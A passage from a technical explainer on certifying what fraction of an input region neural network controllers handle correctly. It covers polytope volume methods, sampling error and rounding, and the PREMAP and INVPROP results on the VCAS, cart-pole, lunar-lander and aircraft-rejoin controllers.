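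Input splitting puts each polytope in its own box, so polytopes can touch only along the cuts. Zhang and colleagues define a disjoint union as one in which no point belongs to two polytopes, but in their own example one polytope has the constraint x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another has −x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0, and a point with x₂ = 0.5 satisfies both. This doesn't affect the volume calculation, because the shared points lie on a flat surface, which has no volume.

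### The volume of one polytope

A polytope arrives as a list of inequalities, which don't directly give its volume. One way to compute the volume in three dimensions is as follows:

1. Find the corners. Take three of the inequalities, turn them into equations and solve them. If the solution satisfies all the other inequalities, it is a corner. Repeat this for every choice of three.
2. Cut the polytope into tetrahedra. Choose one corner as the apex, divide every face that doesn't contain it into triangles, and join each triangle to the apex.
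3. Compute the volume of each tetrahedron. If its corners are v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃, the volume is |det(v₁ − v₀, v₂ − v₀, v₃ − v₀)| / 6.
4. Add up the volumes.

In d dimensions, a simplex with d + 1 corners replaces the tetrahedron, and the divisor is d! = 1 × 2 × … × d. We divide by d! because the determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the edge vectors span, and d! simplices of equal volume fill that box. The unit cube, for example, splits into six tetrahedra, one for each order of the coordinates, such as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃.

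To see the steps at work, scale the three varying inputs to run from 0 to 1 and suppose that the bounds certify the part of the cube where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2. (This is an invented polytope, not one from VCAS.) The cut removes the corner (1, 1, 1) and leaves the other seven. With (0, 0, 0) as the apex, four triangular faces remain:

| Face | Corners other than (0, 0, 0) | Absolute determinant | Volume |
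|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0,1,0), (1,1,0), (0,1,1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| x₃ = 1 | (0,0,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2 | (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 2 | 2/6 |

The total is 5/6, or about 83.3%. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the missing corner is a tetrahedron with a volume of 1/6. This volume would be enough to prove p = 0.8 but not p = 0.9, so the program would have to split further.

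VCAS polytopes are slightly more complicated. Each has at most 14 faces, six from its box and eight from the output constraints. A three-dimensional polytope with 14 faces has at most 24 corners, and finding them means solving at most 364 small systems of equations. Six such polytopes can be split into fewer than 250 tetrahedra, and a computer can add up their volumes almost instantly.

### Faces, corners and the growth of the work

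Lasserre published a method in 1983 that needs no list of corners. It divides the polytope into pyramids, each with a face as its base and the origin as its tip:

volume = (1/d) × the sum over all faces of (distance from the origin to the face's plane) × (area of the face)

The distance counts as negative if the origin is on the outer side of the face. The method computes the area of each face by the same rule in one dimension fewer, and continues down to line segments. In the cut cube, three faces at distance 1 each have area 1/2, so together they contribute 3/2. The slanted face is at distance 2/√3 and has area √3/2, so it contributes 1. The volume is (3/2 + 1)/3 = 5/6, as before.

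Lawrence's method, from 1991, uses one term per corner. Write the inequalities as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ and suppose that exactly d faces meet at every corner. Choose a vector c. At each corner v, write c as a combination γ₁a₁ + … + γ_d a_d of the vectors that belong to the d faces meeting there. Then

volume = Σ over corners v of (c·v)ᵈ / (d! × |det(a₁, …, a_d)| × γ₁ × … × γ_d)

For the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the first inner polytope in the one-neuron example, c = (1, 2) gives the terms 0, −1/2 and 1, which add up to the correct area, 1/2. Because the terms can have opposite signs, they can be much larger than their sum. With c = (1, 1.000001), the last two terms become −500,000 and 500,000.5. Their sum is still 1/2, but if the computer stores only seven digits, rounding can make the computed area useless.

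The cut cube violates Lawrence's condition because four faces meet at (1, 1, 0). Moving the cut slightly would fix this. Polytopes from a trained network rarely violate the condition, because their faces come from weights with no special pattern.

The three methods scale differently. A d-dimensional cube has 2ᵈ corners and 3ᵈ faces of all dimensions, counting its corners and the cube itself. Coning from a corner as above cuts the cube into d! simplices.

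| Inputs | Simplices (d!) | Lawrence: corners (2ᵈ) | Lasserre: faces, if each is computed once (at most 3ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 | 6,561 |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | 32,768 | about 14 million |

Triangulation works poorly on the cube. A polytope with few corners and many faces, such as a high-dimensional octahedron, is easier to triangulate but harder for the other two methods. Büeler, Enge and Fukuda compared implementations of both approaches in 2000 and proposed a hybrid because the best choice depends heavily on the polytope's shape. Exact programs tend to run out of time or memory on general polytopes between roughly ten and twenty dimensions.

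A better program is unlikely to remove this limit. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. This is true even for a cube with a single flat cut, the shape that a network with one output constraint produces. There is a formula for that case. If the cut is a·x ≤ b and all the coefficients aᵢ are positive, then

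volume = (1 / (d! × a₁ × … × a_d)) × Σ over sets S of inputs of (−1)^|S| × max(0, b − Σ_{i in S} aᵢ)ᵈ

For the cut cube this is (2³ − 3 × 1³)/6 = 5/6. But the sum has 2ᵈ terms, one for each subset of the d inputs, so for an image with 784 pixels the number of terms has 237 digits.

Computing exact volume becomes hard as the number of inputs grows, but with three inputs the work grows only moderately with the number of faces. A proof needs only a lower bound that reaches the target p rather than the exact volume, so a program can stop adding tetrahedra once their total reaches p. Where a polytope fills its box, the program can multiply the box's three side lengths instead of triangulating.

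### From an estimate to a proof

The verification algorithm in the 2023 paper combines the refinement loop with the exact volume:

1. Compute the volume of the input region I exactly.
2. If I is not a box, put a box around it and add the inequalities of I to every polytope from then on.
3. Compute a first polytope for the whole region.
4. Run one round of the refinement loop.
5. Estimate the total volume of the polytopes from random points. If the estimate is below p × vol(I), return to step 4.
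6. Otherwise, compute the total volume exactly. If it reaches p × vol(I), return True. If not, return to step 4.

The program stops and returns Unknown after a maximum number of rounds, which is 1,000 in the VCAS example. It returns False only when it splits on neurons and has none left to split.

The estimate in step 5 saves time by postponing the expensive computation until it is likely to succeed. The program wastes one exact computation if the estimate is too high and runs an extra round if it is too low. Neither mistake can produce a wrong True, because True depends on step 6 alone. Zhang and colleagues include step 6 because sampled volumes "cannot provide a sound guarantee".

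The pseudocode in the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *PREMAP*, the extended paper, omits step 6. The program returns True as soon as the estimated volume reaches p × vol(I). It also estimates vol(I), even though the volume of a box is just the product of its side lengths. This version also omits the passage explaining why an exact check is needed, but the soundness proof in the appendix is unchanged. The proof begins by assuming that the program returns True only if "the exact volume" is large enough, which is false for the algorithm as printed.

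The argument therefore proves that the 2023 algorithm is sound, but not the 2025 one. An estimate can exceed the target when the true volume doesn't, so the 2025 algorithm, as printed, can return True for a false property. It can also wrongly return False, because it compares an estimate with the target when no neurons are left to split. The paper may have left out the missing step for simplicity while the software includes it. Restoring that step would prevent wrong True results, but preventing wrong False results would also require an exact comparison.

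### How large the sampling error is

In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 random points per estimate because, in tests on a cart-pole controller, larger samples hardly reduced the number of polytopes further. That is a sensible way to choose the sample size for guiding the search, but a sample used to decide the answer has to meet a different standard. *PREMAP* gives no sample size.

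Suppose that the polytopes fill a share q of the region and that the program draws N points from the whole region. The typical error of the estimate, its standard error, is

√(q(1 − q)/N)

With q = 0.9 and N = 10,000, this is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. If the polytopes fill 89.7% of the region, the estimate reaches 90% about one time in six. If they fill 89.5%, it does so about one time in twenty.

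The actual error is probably smaller, because the program samples each subregion separately. With six subregions of equal size, 10,000 points in each and 90% of each filled, the standard error falls to 0.12 percentage points. Subregions that a polytope fills completely add no error, because every point sampled there lies inside the polytope.

Repeated testing, however, makes a false pass more likely, because the program checks the estimate after every round and stops the first time it passes. If the true share stayed at 89.5% for ten rounds, and the program drew 10,000 fresh points from the whole region each time, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 41%. Reusing old points for unchanged subregions would lower that chance. But if the program reused the points from tuning the slopes, the estimate would tend to be too high, because the tuning favours polytopes that contain those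 points.

These errors matter most for results close to the threshold. *PREMAP* reports two further properties, for other controllers, where the required share is 90% and the achieved share is 90.0%. When the two shares are this close, even a small sampling error could determine whether the verdict is True or not yet.

### The 90.8% result

For VCAS, the program needed six polytopes, so it cut the region five times. It reached the target in 5.620 seconds. The polytopes' exact volume was 90.8% of the region's, which proves the property with p = 0.9.

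*PREMAP* lists the same example with the same six polytopes, 90.8% and 5.620 seconds, but does not call the volume exact. A new run would be unlikely to take the same time to the millisecond, especially with the newer splitting rule, so this is almost certainly the 2023 result, based on an exact volume. Even if 90.8% were a sampling estimate, it would be fairly safely above the 90% threshold. The margin would be more than two and a half standard errors assuming 10,000 points for the whole region, or more than six assuming 10,000 for each of six equal subregions.

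The 5.620 seconds means something slightly different in each paper. In the 2023 paper, it is the time to reach the target, before the exact computation. *PREMAP* says that the program verified the property in that time. The difference is probably negligible for six small polytopes in three dimensions, but it would not be for a controller with many more inputs.

The proof leaves at most 9.2% of the region where the network could give some other advisory, and it doesn't show where those encounters are. They could be scattered through the region, or they could all be ones in which the aircraft are close together, which a pilot would care about most. In an altitude range of 8,000 feet, a layer 736 feet thick makes up 9.2%. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the network gives the wrong advisory in every encounter in which the intruder is less than 736 feet below, since the share would still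 be 90.8%, though nothing suggests that it does.

Adding the inequality h ≥ −1,000 to each of the six polytopes and recomputing their volumes would give a certified proportion for the closest thousand feet. If that proportion were low, the program could keep splitting there. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a breakdown, and neither paper states which of the nine networks the property concerns.

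### What an exact preimage costs

For networks of this size, one can also compute the exact share instead of a lower bound. Matoba and Fleuret did this for aircraft networks in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). Their method lists all the polytopes that make up the preimage by fixing whether each hidden neuron's input is positive or negative. Each such sign pattern gives at most one polytope.

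The one-neuron example has two patterns. If the neuron is inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and every output is allowed, which gives an area of 0.5. If it is active, the good inputs are those with 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, which have an area of 0.375. The total is 0.875, the true share. Because this method computes the whole preimage, it can refute a property as well as prove it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on all nine VCAS networks. They used a larger region than in the property above, with h from −8,000 to 8,000, v from −100 to 100 and an intruder that climbs at 30 feet per second. The target coverage ratio was again 90%, here for the advisory "clear of conflict".

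| Network | Exact: polytopes | Exact: time (s) | Inner: polytopes | Inner: time (s) | Inner: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 6,349 | 13 | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 120 | 6,326 | 11 | 10.4 | 90.4% |
| 3 | 253 | 6,328 | 18 | 18.1 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 165 | 6,435 | 11 | 10.4 | 90.4% |
| 5 | 122 | 6,367 | 11 | 10.9 | 91.1% |
| 6 | 162 | 6,382 | 10 | 9.2 | 92.0% |
| 7 | 62 | 6,374 | 6 | 4.5 | 92.8% |
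| 8 | 120 | 6,341 | 14 | 13.7 | 91.3% |
| 9 | 125 | 6,367 | 11 | 10.8 | 90.3% |
| Average | 131 | 6,363 | 12 | 11.3 | 91.0% |

The exact method took an hour and three quarters per network, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that their method was 564 times faster. But the exact method's times hardly vary, even though the third network's preimage has five times as many polytopes as the first's. Something other than the number of polytopes must determine how long the exact method takes.

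The program that computes the exact preimages appears to go through every sign pattern of the hidden neurons, including those that no input produces. The parking network has 20 hidden neurons in these experiments, which gives 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million, and its exact preimages took about 3,175 seconds on average. Each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns, and VCAS, with 21 neurons, took almost exactly twice as long. Both times work out to 3.03 milliseconds per pattern. At that rate, 30 neurons would take more than a month and 64 neurons more than a billion years.

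Most of that work is unnecessary for networks as small as these. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary. In three dimensions, 21 planes divide space into at most 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 pieces, so at most 1,562 of the roughly two million patterns can occur. For the parking network, 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 pieces. A pattern that occurs may take longer to process than an empty one, but even at a hundred times the average time per pattern, 1,562 patterns would take about eight minutes. Some methods visit only the pieces that exist, moving from each one to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager published one in 2021.

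The factor of 564 is therefore the advantage over an exhaustive search. An efficient exact method could well be practical for VCAS and would settle the property for every value of p. The case for inner approximations is stronger for networks with more inputs and layers, because the number of pieces that occur grows quickly.

Some of the speed also comes from choosing well where to split. On the first VCAS network, the 2023 program needed 13 polytopes. It needed 72 when it always cut the longest side of a box, and 56 when it picked the next subregion at random. On the parking network, the program's own rule and the longest-side rule both needed four.

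The newer version of the program needed more inner polytopes for VCAS, an average of 15 instead of 12, but took about the same time. Its outer approximations took much less computation. Zhang and colleagues report an average of one polytope and about one second per network, with a volume only 4.1% larger than the preimage. An outer approximation that tight would refute p = 0.9 whenever the true share is below about 86%. Other advisories can be harder. For the third, one network required 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

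### What "exact" means on a computer

In these papers, an exact volume is one that the program calculates without sampling random points. The arithmetic still involves rounding, because Zhang and colleagues built the polytopes with the Parma Polyhedra Library and computed their volumes with Qhull, which works with numbers of about 16 digits.

The cut cube shows how rounding can affect a comparison. Suppose the requirement is p = 5/6, which the polytope meets exactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 in that order gives a number slightly smaller than the one stored for 5/6, so the program would wrongly report that the polytope falls short. This error is on the safe side, but other sums come out too large, which could make a polytope that falls short appear to meet the requirement. Computing with exact fractions avoids the problem. This is possible because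 every floating-point number is a fraction, so a polytope with floating-point coefficients has corners and a volume that are fractions too.

Rounding in the linear bounds is more serious, because the proof assumes that Lᵢ(x) never exceeds gᵢ(x). Neural network software often stores numbers to only about seven digits, and a bound that is slightly too high lets a thin layer of unproven inputs into the polytope, an error that computing the volume exactly doesn't fix.

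For VCAS, we can calculate how much of this error the result could tolerate. In the rescaled coordinates, the region has a surface area of 10, and each of the five cuts adds at most 4, so the six boxes have a total surface area of at most 30. A convex polytope never has more surface area than the box around it, so moving every face of every polytope inward by 0.0004 removes a volume of at most 0.012. The margin between 90.8% and 90% is a volume of about 0.016, or at least 0.015 if we allow for the rounding of 90.8, so the proof would still hold. A shift of 0.0004 corresponds to about three feet of altitude. An error of 0.00001 in a bound would move a face that far only if the bound were almost flat, with a slope below 0.025.

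The network in an aircraft also rounds, so its scores differ slightly from those of the function f in the proof. The real system could choose another advisory where "clear of conflict" leads by less than the rounding error. A program could guard against both problems by requiring Lᵢ(x) ≥ ε instead of Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0, with ε larger than the combined rounding error of the bounds and the network. The polytopes would shrink slightly, and their volume would then support a claim about the software in the aircraft.

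## Cart-pole, lunar-lander and aircraft-rejoin controllers: what a proportion adds and what it costs

The VCAS network had three varying inputs and 21 hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues also ran their method on three larger controllers trained by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). These networks have four or eight inputs and at least 128 hidden neurons, too many for the program that lists every piece of the preimage.

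In the cart-pole task, the network balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the lunar-lander task, the network has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Its inputs are the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. In the rejoin task, the network guides a wingman aircraft to within a certain radius of a lead aircraft. Its inputs are the position, heading and velocity of both aircraft. Four of its outputs score rudder settings and the other four score throttle settings, and the controller takes the best-scoring setting in each group.

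| Controller | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Required action | Output inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 × 64 | push left | 1 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | fire main engine | 3 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | first rudder setting and first throttle setting | 6 |

### After the verifier answers "no"

Zhang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and PREMAP on two cart-pole problems modelled on the 2022 verification competition. In the first, the pole's angular velocity lies between −1.642 and −1.546. α,β-CROWN proved in 3.3 seconds that the network always chooses the required action, and PREMAP covered the whole region with one polytope in 1.1 seconds. The second problem widens the range 17-fold, to [−1.642, 0]. α,β-CROWN returned "no" after 6.9 seconds, because the network chooses the wrong action somewhere in the region. PREMAP produced two polytopes in 3.6 seconds, with a coverage ratio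 of 94.9%.

As with the parking lots, this coverage ratio is not the certified proportion. The two are related by

certified proportion = coverage ratio × true share

The true share is the fraction of the region on which the network chooses the required action, and neither paper gives it for this question. Here is what a coverage of 94.9% would certify for four possible values:

| True share | Certified proportion | Is p = 0.9 true? | Do the polytopes prove it? |
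|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.0% | yes | yes |
| 95% | 90.2% | yes | yes |
| 92% | 87.3% | yes | no |
| 50% | 47.5% | no | no |

α,β-CROWN's "no" rules out a true share of 100%, so the certified proportion is below 94.9%. The published figures don't narrow it down any further. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn in the 2023 paper that the coverage ratio measures the quality of the approximation and is not a formal guarantee. The missing number would have been easy to report, since it is just the volume of two polytopes divided by the volume of a box.

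The times are also hard to compare because the tools produce different results. α,β-CROWN finds a specific bad input. PREMAP produces polytopes that contain only good inputs, but they miss 5.1% of the good inputs, so an input outside them could be good or bad. PREMAP may well find a counterexample too, because it runs the network on random points to estimate the volume of the preimage, and any point with the wrong action disproves the yes/no property.

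The polytopes are most useful when a state is uncertain. If we know the cart's exact state, we can simply run the network and see what it does. But if each measurement xᵢ could be off by up to εᵢ, we want to know what the network does on a whole box of states. For a polytope with the inequality a·x + b ≥ 0, the lowest value of the left-hand side over that box is

a·x + b − (|a₁|ε₁ + … + |a_d|ε_d)

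If this value is zero or more for every inequality of one polytope, the network chooses the required action for every state that the measurement allows. The check takes a few multiplications and doesn't use the certified proportion. Beforehand, the proportion gives a rough indication of how much of the region such a check could cover.

### Two properties with a 90% requirement

Zhang and colleagues do report certified proportions for two of the controllers, with p = 0.9 in each case.

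| Controller | Polytopes | Time (s) | Reported proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% |
| Lunar lander | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% |

In the cart-pole property, the cart is up to 1 unit to the right of the centre and moves right at a speed of up to 0.5. The pole leans right by up to 0.1 radians and rotates left at up to 0.2 radians per second. In these states, the network should push left.

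That requirement is questionable in part of the region. At one corner, the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and isn't rotating. Pushing the cart left there moves the hinge out from under the pole, which then falls faster to the right. A good controller might push right in such states, which would violate the property. The 90% measures agreement with a rule chosen for the whole box, so some of the remaining 10% could be sensible behaviour.

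In the lunar-lander property, the craft is to the left of the pad and above it, moves right at a speed between 1 and 2, and descends at a speed between 1 and 2. The network should fire the main engine to avoid a hard landing. (The paper writes this as the second output being the highest. In the standard version of the game, the second action fires a side engine and the third fires the main one, so either this network orders its actions differently or the label is wrong.)

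The lander took 35 times as long as the cart-pole, although its hidden layers are the same size. It needed more cuts, and each cut took more computation. Before each cut, the program tries cutting along every input, and each trial produces two candidate polytopes. If it makes one cut at a time, it computes about 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 candidates for the cart-pole and 119 × 8 × 2 = 1,904 for the lander. Each lander candidate also needs three lower bounds instead of one.

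Both reported proportions are right at the threshold, where the sampling error of the algorithm as printed matters most. An exact check looks feasible. Cart-pole has one output inequality, so each polytope is a four-dimensional box cut by one hyperplane. The volume formula for a cut box needs at most 2⁴ = 16 terms, or 176 for all eleven polytopes. A lander polytope has eight dimensions and at most 19 faces, so it has at most 1,729 corners. All 120 lander polytopes together have at most about 207,000 corners. Lawrence's method uses one term per corner and can add up that many quickly, provided the program guards against rounding error.

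The lander has another problem, which exact volumes would not solve. For its other experiments, *PREMAP* lets each leg indicator range from 0.9 to 1. In the standard game an indicator is either 0 or 1, so only the states in this box with both indicators at exactly 1 can occur. These states form a six-dimensional slice of the eight-dimensional box, so they have zero volume. If the 90% property uses the same ranges, which the paper doesn't state, the network could fail on the entire slice and still satisfy the property. Because the network is continuous, it would also fail in a layer around the slice, but that layer could be thin enough to lower the share only slightly if the network's scores change steeply enough near 1. The states in the slice are also odd, because both legs are on the ground while the craft is above the pad and falling.

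We can solve this the way we handled the fixed climb rate in VCAS, by setting both indicators to a value they actually take (0 for a craft in the air) and removing them from the list of inputs. The property would then have six inputs, and the program would have fewer cuts to try.

### How the cost grows with the region

To measure the computation needed, Zhang and colleagues widened the range of one input at a time and kept the target coverage fixed at 0.75 for inner approximations and 1.25 for outer ones. They limited the program to 1,000 rounds of cuts.

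| Controller and varied input | Range | Inner polytopes | Time (s) | Outer polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, angular velocity | −2 to −1 | 25 | 13.3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| | −2 to −0.5 | 42 | 19.7 | 8 | 5.8 |
| | −2 to 0 | 66 | 30.6 | 22 | 11.5 |
| Lander, vertical velocity | −1 to 0 | 18 | 14.5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| | −2 to 0 | 67 | 48.5 | 23 | 19.2 |
| | −4 to 0 | 97 | 76.2 | 90 | 72.3 |
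| Rejoin, wingman's vertical position | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 182.8 | 20 | 18.7 |
| | −0.2 to 0.2 | 409 | 323.8 | 23 | 24.8 |
| | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 589.9 | 43 | 41.5 |

For inner approximations, Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear in the size of the region. The rejoin controller fits this closely: a range three times as wide needed 3.2 times as many polytopes and took 3.2 times as long. For the other two controllers, polytopes and time grew somewhat faster than the range.

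Linear growth here means growth in proportion to the region's volume when only one input varies. Doubling the range of all eight rejoin inputs would multiply the volume by 2⁸ = 256. If the number of polytopes and the running time grew in proportion, the smallest rejoin problem would go from 211 polytopes and three minutes to about 54,000 polytopes and 13 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the real figures could be lower if some of the inputs barely affect the network's output.

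In the 2023 paper, which used slightly different regions, the rejoin controller needed 61 polytopes and 78 seconds when the wingman's position ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. With a range of −0.3 to 0.3, the program reached its limit of 1,000 rounds after 21 minutes, with a coverage of only 57.6%. The newer program reached 75% on its version of the wider region, but we can't credit all of the improvement to better software because the regions differed. The wingman's velocity, for example, ranged from −1.5 to 0 in the older experiment and from −0.5 to 0.5 in the newer one.

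None of the inner approximations in the table could prove p = 0.9. A coverage of about 75% certifies at most about 75% of the region, even if the network gives allowed outputs everywhere. To certify 90%, the coverage must be at least 90%, and more if some outputs are not allowed. For instance, if the network gives allowed outputs on 95% of the region, the polytopes must cover 94.7% of the preimage.

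Each further percentage point can require many more polytopes than the last. The polytopes first fill the easy interior of the preimage, leaving a thin layer near its boundary. Halving the side lengths of the boxes along that boundary can multiply their number by 2 when there are two inputs, by 8 when there are four, and by 128 when there are eight. The faces of the polytopes can slant to follow the boundary, so the actual growth is often much slower. For cart-pole, the number of polytopes rose roughly linearly as Zhang and colleagues raised the target from 50% to 90%. For the rejoin controller, it rose steeply towards the end. Neither paper reports a 90% proof for that controller.

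Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the network and partly to the number of output inequalities. The number of inequalities matters because a point belongs to the inner polytope only if every lower bound is zero or more there. If each bound wrongly excludes 5% of the good inputs, the polytope for cart-pole, which has one inequality, misses 5% of them. The polytope for the rejoin controller, which has six, can miss up to 30% if the bounds exclude different inputs.

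Outer approximations took less computation in every row of the table, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The sides of the box can serve as bounds for an outer polytope, because the box already contains every good input in it. They don't help with an inner polytope, where every point has to be proved good. An outer approximation is therefore a first test that takes little computation, although at a coverage of 1.25 it refutes p = 0.9 only if the true share is below 72%.

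### Choosing the cut: fewer polytopes or less time

With eight inputs, a poor choice of where to cut adds a lot of computation. The older rule for choosing a cut uses only the volume of the new polytopes, while the smoothed rule also counts how close sample points are to falling inside them. Suppose two candidate cuts both leave the polytopes empty, but at a typical sample point the smallest lower bound is −0.5 after the first cut and −3 after the second. Both cuts score 0 under the old rule. The new rule applies the sigmoid function to these bounds, which gives about 0.38 and 0.05, so it selects the first cut.

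The average savings of 43.6% in polytopes and 51.0% in time come largely from the lander, where the savings were 80.8% and 81.2%. If those averages are plain means over the three controllers, savings for the other two averaged about 25% in polytopes and 36% in time. Average savings for outer approximations were similar, at 50.8% in polytopes and 49.6% in time.

Fewer polytopes don't always mean less time. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the older rule with the simple habit of cutting the longest side of the box:

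| Controller | Longest side: polytopes | Time (s) | Try every input: polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 34 | 12.3 | 32 | 17.2 |
| Lunar lander | 238 | 119.7 | 130 | 154.9 |
| Rejoin | 105 | 65.9 | 83 | 112.0 |

Trying every input produced fewer polytopes but took longer for all three controllers. In a proof, each polytope avoided saves an exact volume computation. On the lander, the extra 35 seconds removed 108 polytopes, which saves time overall if computing an exact volume takes more than a third of a second. On the rejoin controller, an extra 46 seconds removed only 22, so the break-even point is about two seconds per volume. The smoothed rule probably changes this balance for the lander, since a saving of 80% would more than make up for the lost time.

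The choice of which subregion to cut next matters even more. When the program chose at random, it needed 481 polytopes instead of 130 for the lander, and it ran out of rounds on the rejoin controller at a coverage of 61.8%.

For controllers with few inputs, splitting along inputs also tends to need fewer polytopes than splitting by the sign of a neuron. On three small regions, Zhang and colleagues needed 3, 36 and 2 polytopes with input splitting, compared with 106, 134 and 226 with neuron splitting. One input split can make many neurons stable at once. On the lander, however, neuron splitting was faster, taking 14 seconds instead of 35.

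### Tightening the bounds with the output constraint

Cutting the region is one way to narrow the range of values that enter a neuron. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, INVPROP, which was compared with PREMAP on the parking network. An ordinary verifier computes each neuron's range from the input region alone, while INVPROP also uses an assumption about the output. If we only care about inputs that produce a certain kind of output, we can ignore any neuron value incompatible with that output.

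The one-neuron example from the parking section shows the effect. There the inputs x₁ and x₂ range over the unit square, h = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, and an output is allowed when

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(h) ≥ 0

Suppose that we want to enclose the bad inputs. For these, ReLU(h) is at least 0.5 (we can include the boundary, which has no area). We look for the lowest value that h can take under this condition. INVPROP adds the condition to the quantity it minimises, multiplied by a number γ ≥ 0:

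h + γ(0.5 − ReLU(h))

For a bad input the bracket is zero or less, so this expression is never larger than h. Its minimum over the whole region is a valid lower bound on h for bad inputs, whatever γ is. The program replaces ReLU(h) with its upper line, (h + 1)/2, which turns the expression into h(1 − γ/2). With γ = 0, the condition has no effect and the bound is −1, as before. The bound improves to −0.5 with γ = 1 and to 0 with γ = 2. Raising γ above 2 makes the bound worse, so the program uses gradient ascent to search for the best value.

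We now know that h ≥ 0 for every bad input, so the neuron is active and ReLU(h) equals h, with no approximation. Repeating the calculation gives h(1 − γ) + 0.5γ, and with γ = 1 the bound is 0.5. After two rounds and no cuts, INVPROP has found that every bad input satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which describes exactly the bad triangle. The rest of the square has an area of 0.875, which is the true share. PREMAP needed two cuts to reach the same result.

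The second round helped because the first had changed the neuron's range. In a deep network, a better range in a late layer can improve the ranges in earlier layers, and those can improve the late layer again. Kotha and colleagues therefore repeat the pass from the last layer to the first until the bounds stop improving. In one of their control problems, this repetition shrank the enclosing set by a factor of about 10,000.

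For an outer approximation of the preimage, the program assumes that the output is allowed. An inner approximation needs the opposite assumption, because a bound that holds only for good inputs doesn't guarantee that bad ones are excluded. For example, the constant 0 is a valid lower bound on g for good inputs, where g is zero or more, but an inner polytope defined by that bound would include the whole region. A lower bound L that holds on the bad inputs excludes them, because L(x) ≤ g(x) < 0 at each one. With several output inequalities, the program has to assume a violation of each in turn and tighten the ranges separately, which means six runs for the rejoin controller.

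Kotha and colleagues designed INVPROP to compute outer approximations of sets, such as the states from which a vehicle could reach an obstacle. On a control problem with two state variables, their bounds were 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and were computed 2.5 times faster. On a quadrotor with six state variables, the bounds were 257 times tighter and were computed 3.29 times faster. INVPROP also helps with the yes/no check. If assuming that a counterexample exists leaves some neuron with no possible value, then there is no counterexample. The verifier α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP.

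### INVPROP and PREMAP on the three controllers

The original INVPROP software handled only two inputs. For the 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues used an updated version that computes both kinds of approximation for networks with more inputs.

| Controller | Method | Inner polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) | Outer polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | INVPROP | 81 | 0.760 | 19.8 | 196 | 1.119 | 224.7 |
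| | PREMAP | 25 | 0.766 | 13.3 | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Lunar lander | INVPROP | 256 | 0.756 | 325.2 | 221 | 1.378 | 358.4 |
| | PREMAP | 12 | 0.759 | 8.1 | 90 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
| Rejoin | INVPROP | 295 | 0.441 | 360.7 | 205 | 1.876 | 361.2 |
| | PREMAP | 20 | 0.765 | 12.7 | 13 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

PREMAP reached coverages of about 0.75 and 1.25 in all six cases and was always faster than INVPROP, by a factor of 40 for inner approximations of the lander. INVPROP missed those levels in three cases. All three runs ended at about 360 seconds, which suggests that a six-minute time limit stopped them.

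The paper doesn't state the input regions for this comparison. PREMAP's two cart-pole results match two rows of the earlier table to the last printed digit, so the inner approximation apparently covers angular velocities from −2 to −1 and the outer one from −2 to −0.5. The rejoin region must have been smaller or easier than any in the earlier table, where PREMAP needed at least 211 inner polytopes.

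On the outer approximation of cart-pole, INVPROP took 225 seconds, 39 times as long as PREMAP, but part of that time went into producing a tighter result. INVPROP reached a coverage of 1.119, while PREMAP could stop at 1.25. The table doesn't show how long INVPROP took to reach 1.25.

Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's lead to how it chooses subregions and cuts. If they are right, the comparison is better evidence about splitting rules than about the value of using output constraints. On the parking network, where there are only two inputs to choose from, INVPROP computed tighter outer approximations than PREMAP and did so faster. The two ideas are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining them. The combination would give better bounds but require more work on each subregion, because the time needed to tighten every layer with the output constraint grows with the square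 of the number of layers, while the time needed to compute PREMAP's bounds grows linearly. The difference is small with two hidden layers but would matter for deeper controllers.

### Larger controllers

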